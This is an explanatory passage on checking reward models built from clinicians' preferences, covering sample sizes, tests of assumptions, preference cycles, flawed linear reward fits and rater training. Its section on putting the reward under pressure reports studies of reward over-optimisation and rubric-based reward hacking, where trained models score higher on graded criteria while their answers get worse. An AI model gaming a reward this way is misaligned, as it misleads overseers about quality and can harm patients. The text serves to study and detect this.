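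Averages also hide rare, serious errors. Suppose a panel of clinicians carefully judges 60 pairs of replies to emergencies, and the reward agrees with the panel every time. The reward could still be wrong on up to 5% of such pairs. If emergencies make up one question in 50, a random sample of 100 pairs will contain about two, so emergencies need their own sample.

Fresh comparisons from the same clinicians won't reveal mistakes they repeat from the elicitation. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of such systematic errors. It leaves open whether weighting answers by confidence, letting raters discuss their views or giving them more time would help. In the meantime, it makes sense to send some of the pairs to clinicians who weren't involved in the elicitation, and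 to include some with a known answer, such as two replies whose doses a pharmacist has checked.

### Testing one assumption at a time

A low agreement rate shows that something is wrong but not what. Pairs written to test a particular assumption are more informative, and the number of answers needed is fairly easy to calculate.

The developer looks for a missing attribute by showing five clinicians 20 pairs in which both replies have the same attribute scores, which takes 100 answers. If nothing is missing, each answer is a coin toss, and all five clinicians will agree on about one of the 20 pairs. Suppose instead that tone is missing and differs in seven of the pairs, and that nine in ten clinicians prefer the calmer reply. All five will then agree on about five of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Before adding an attribute, the developer should score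 the replies in these pairs by hand, because the grader may have given two different replies the same scores by mistake.

Comparing predicted choice frequencies with actual ones will detect a missing interaction that changes only the strength of a preference, while counting correct rankings won't. In the earlier example, being short was worth 3 points in an accurate emergency reply but only 0.5 in an inaccurate one. If these points are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a reward that uses 3 for both predicts that clinicians will choose the shorter of two inaccurate replies in 19 of 20 comparisons, but they will actually choose it in about 12. The test also needs 20 comparisons between accurate replies as a control, because careless answers would lower the rate for both kinds of reply.

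Cycles are harder to test for, because wrong answers can create them. Suppose a clinician has a consistent ranking of three replies and compares all three pairs, with probability $p$ of a wrong answer each time. Her answers form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 19% when $p$ is a quarter. Random answers would form one 25% of the time, so the number of cycles alone is nearly useless. It helps to repeat the three comparisons whenever they form a cycle, because an accidental cycle recurs in the same direction about 12% of the time, compared with 42% for a cycle in her actual preferences. Ten sets of three replies take 30 answers, plus about six for the repeats.

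### Putting the reward under pressure

All these checks use replies that the assistant or the developer would normally write, whereas training searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one reply in 100 is bad but outscores all the others because it contains a phrase that the grader scores wrongly. A sample of 100 pairs will contain about two such replies, which hardly affects the agreement rate. But if the developer generates 16 replies and picks the one with the highest score, that reply will be bad 15% of the time. With 256 replies, it will be bad 92% of the time.

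*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on over-optimisation in which a fixed reward model replaced human annotators. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the "true" reward, given by the fixed model, at first rose with the square root of the distance and then declined.

Rewards built from written criteria have the same problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on models trained for clinical consultations with a reward that combined rubric criteria. Coverage, which the published scores measure, rose by 5 points. Appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level, but the drop appeared only on physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. The same judge model scored both, so a difference between judges can't explain the result. When two other judge models compared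 the answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all pairs.

A stronger grader removes only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between a grader that marks criteria as met when they aren't and a rubric that leaves out something important, such as conciseness or factual precision. In a medical test with a strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's reply on 78.4%.

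Language models gave all of these verdicts, so clinicians might have disagreed with them. Still, similar judges reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubric, which is good evidence that the rubric left out something that otherwise affects their verdicts.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit particular criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. But dropping criteria at random can't add one that nobody wrote, so a developer still needs people to look at the results.

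This check can be fairly small. Clinicians compare replies from the trained and the original model without knowing which is which. If they prefer the original two thirds of the time, 50 comparisons give a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%, which is enough to show that training has done harm. Repeating the comparison at several stages of training is worthwhile because quality may rise before it falls. A developer can also run a version of this test before any training by using the reward model to pick the highest-scoring reply out of 16 and then out of 256, and asking clinicians to compare each with a random reply. If the choice from 256 wins less often than the choice from 16, selecting more strongly for reward is already producing worse replies.

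### When several people share one set of weights

A weighted sum may describe each clinician's preferences perfectly and still fail when the developer fits one set of weights to everybody's answers. Suppose three clinicians compare replies A, B and C, which are rated on two attributes, detail and plain language. Two of the clinicians care only about detail and prefer C to B and B to A. The third cares only about plain language and prefers A to B and B to C.

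| Reply | Detail | Plain language | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.47 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| D (not compared) | 2 | 7 | −0.94 |

The clinicians split two to one on every pair, and the Bradley-Terry model fits best when B's reward is 0.47 above A's and C's is 0.47 above B's. Going from A to B adds two points of detail and loses three of plain language, while going from B to C adds one and loses two. The two steps can only raise the reward equally if both attributes have the same weight. The two ratings add up to 7 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so that weight must be negative for C to come first. The fitted reward therefore falls by 0.47 for each extra point of detail or plain language, although no clinician objects to either.

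Reply D is more detailed than A and uses plainer language. All three clinicians would prefer D, but its reward is 0.94 points lower than A's, so training would favour replies that are vaguer and harder to read.

Adding the comparison between A and D to the data would be enough to put D above A in this example. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that even if every pair is in the data, the best-fitting linear reward can reverse a preference that everyone shares, both under the Bradley-Terry model and under a wide range of other fitting methods. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this can happen with just four replies, one of them a near-copy of another but slightly better on both attributes. These two replies get almost the same score whatever the weights are, so ranking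 them the wrong way round hardly worsens the fit. The comparisons on which people disagree then determine the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. They also point out that large groups of people rarely agree unanimously about anything. They consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, since a reply that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher reward.

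For linear rewards, they prove that under certain assumptions the failure disappears if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the two replies are the same distance apart in every pair. The comparisons among A, B and C fall far short of these conditions, because each trades plain language for detail. Pairs that differ in a single attribute, which earlier sections recommended for other reasons, would make the data more even.

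Another solution is to estimate each clinician's weights separately and average them. If one reply scores higher than another under every clinician's weights, it also scores higher under the average. With three clinicians this takes three times as many answers, and the developer has to decide how to put their scales in common units.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the preferences that a group holds unanimously or by majority. They give each reply $c$ its own correction $\varepsilon_c$, called slack, and look for the smallest total correction that makes the reward agree with all of those preferences:

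$$\min \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(a_c - a_{c'}) + \varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_{c'} \ge \eta \ \text{ whenever the group prefers } c \text{ to } c'$$

Here $a_c$ is the reply's list of attribute scores, each weight in $w$ lies between −1 and 1, and $\eta$ is the smallest gap that counts as a preference. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough preferences to break the cycles but keeps every unanimous one.

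Suppose length is the only attribute, with short, medium and long replies scored 0, 1 and 2. The clinicians like medium replies best, then long ones, then short ones. A linear reward can't put medium first, because it either rises or falls steadily with length. With $\eta = 1$, the smallest total slack is 1.5, all of it added to the medium reply. The weight for length is 0.5, so the short, medium and long replies score 0, 2 and 1. The developer learns that the linear form is inadequate and that it fails on the medium reply.

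For replies A to D, the slack is zero. A reward equal to the detail rating agrees with the majority on every pair and also puts D above A, so suitable weights existed and the fitting procedure did not find them. This reward also ignores the third clinician, which may not be what the developer wants. A nonzero slack calls for some caution, because the chosen $\eta$ may be too large.

New replies have no slack, so the weights alone have to rank them. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each preference that the weights don't satisfy by themselves. They tested this on 500 questions from a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four statements. The weights reversed 1.39% of the majority and unanimous preferences, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley-Terry model. However, they counted these errors on the rankings they used for fitting, and they fitted 768 weights to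 at most 3,000 pairs, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on new statements.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

If people don't answer in the way a reward model assumes, a developer can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery van drives across a grid, earning and losing points. Participants first learned how the points worked, then compared pairs of short routes, most of which stopped before the van reached its destination.

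The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two rules. Under the points rule, the better route is the one that has earned more points so far. Under the decision rule, it is the one with the better driving decisions, so a route that leaves the van close to its destination can beat one that has just picked up a coin. The three interventions were showing people the relevant numbers for each route, training them to apply a rule, and changing only the wording of the question, for example by replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes. The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule without and with each intervention.

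| Intervention | Points rule | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then comparing routes in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In practice, a developer can't show participants the numbers, because the developer would already have to know the reward. Training participants worked about as well within the same game, but they didn't carry the decision rule over to a new game, perhaps because they found it tiring to calculate. Rewording the question takes almost no effort and had a moderate effect for the points rule.

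These results come from small groups, with about 40 people in each when the researchers showed the numbers and only nine or ten in the other experiments. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for poor comprehension or attention. People who received training took about twice as long to finish as those who didn't.

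After people were trained on the points rule, their answers matched it much more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers performed worse than the rewards learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the points rule itself, which can leave the reward underdetermined.

The researchers say the interventions leave people's underlying reward alone and change only how people express it. The experiment can't really test this, because the researchers supplied the reward and the participants had no preferences of their own at stake. After the first training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for the decision rule and 4.2 for the points rule. Many people had evidently learned to apply a rule they often disagreed with.

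Whether an intervention improves the measurement probably depends on what it tells people. Asking a clinician which reply she would want her patient to receive makes the question clearer. But if a frightening tone matters to her, telling her to judge replies only by accuracy and length hides the fact that the reward model omits tone, because her answers then fit the model better. The fresh comparisons should therefore come from clinicians who haven't had the training and who answer a neutral question. If trained and untrained clinicians prefer different finished assistants, the training has changed more than how they express their preferences.

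### Questions to ask about a claimed saving

Checks count towards the number of judgements, and they can use up much of a saving. For the medical example, the totals look like this:

| Answers for | Statements and lottery questions | Placing all 16 kinds of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Building the reward | 46 | 161 |
| Fresh comparisons | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs with identical scores | 100 | 100 |
| One suspected interaction | 40 | Not needed |
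| Cycles | 36 | 36 |
| Replies after training, at one stage | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 372 | 447 |

The saving falls from more than two thirds to about a sixth. However, the example is very small, and the figures for building the reward are based on error-free answers. With ten attributes, placing all 1,024 kinds of reply would take more than 4,000 answers, and a few hundred checks would barely change the comparison.

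When someone else claims to need far fewer judgements, these questions help to establish what the claim means:

- What was the baseline, and how precisely did the test measure both methods? More data often adds very little, as in the tests of CDRRM, so a new method that happens to score a fraction of a point too high can appear to need a twelfth of the data.
- Did people give the answers? They didn't for Google DeepMind's tenfold saving, or for the claim that a sixth of the data is enough.
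- Which earlier labels are already inside the judge model? Running the same judge with a good ready-made prompt, as in the tests of the rubric from 70 comparisons, shows how much the new answers add.
- How much work was each answer? Paid hours, listed separately for experts and others, are a better measure than the number of answers. They should include any training and the time of people whose answers the researchers excluded.
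- Did the check use the same judge and the same criteria as the training? Changing the judge can reveal grading errors, but a new judge with the old rubric will overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. In the clinical consultation test, the original judge found the damage as soon as it had different criteria. The most convincing check is to have people who have never seen the rubric compare the finished system's replies with those of the system it is meant to replace.
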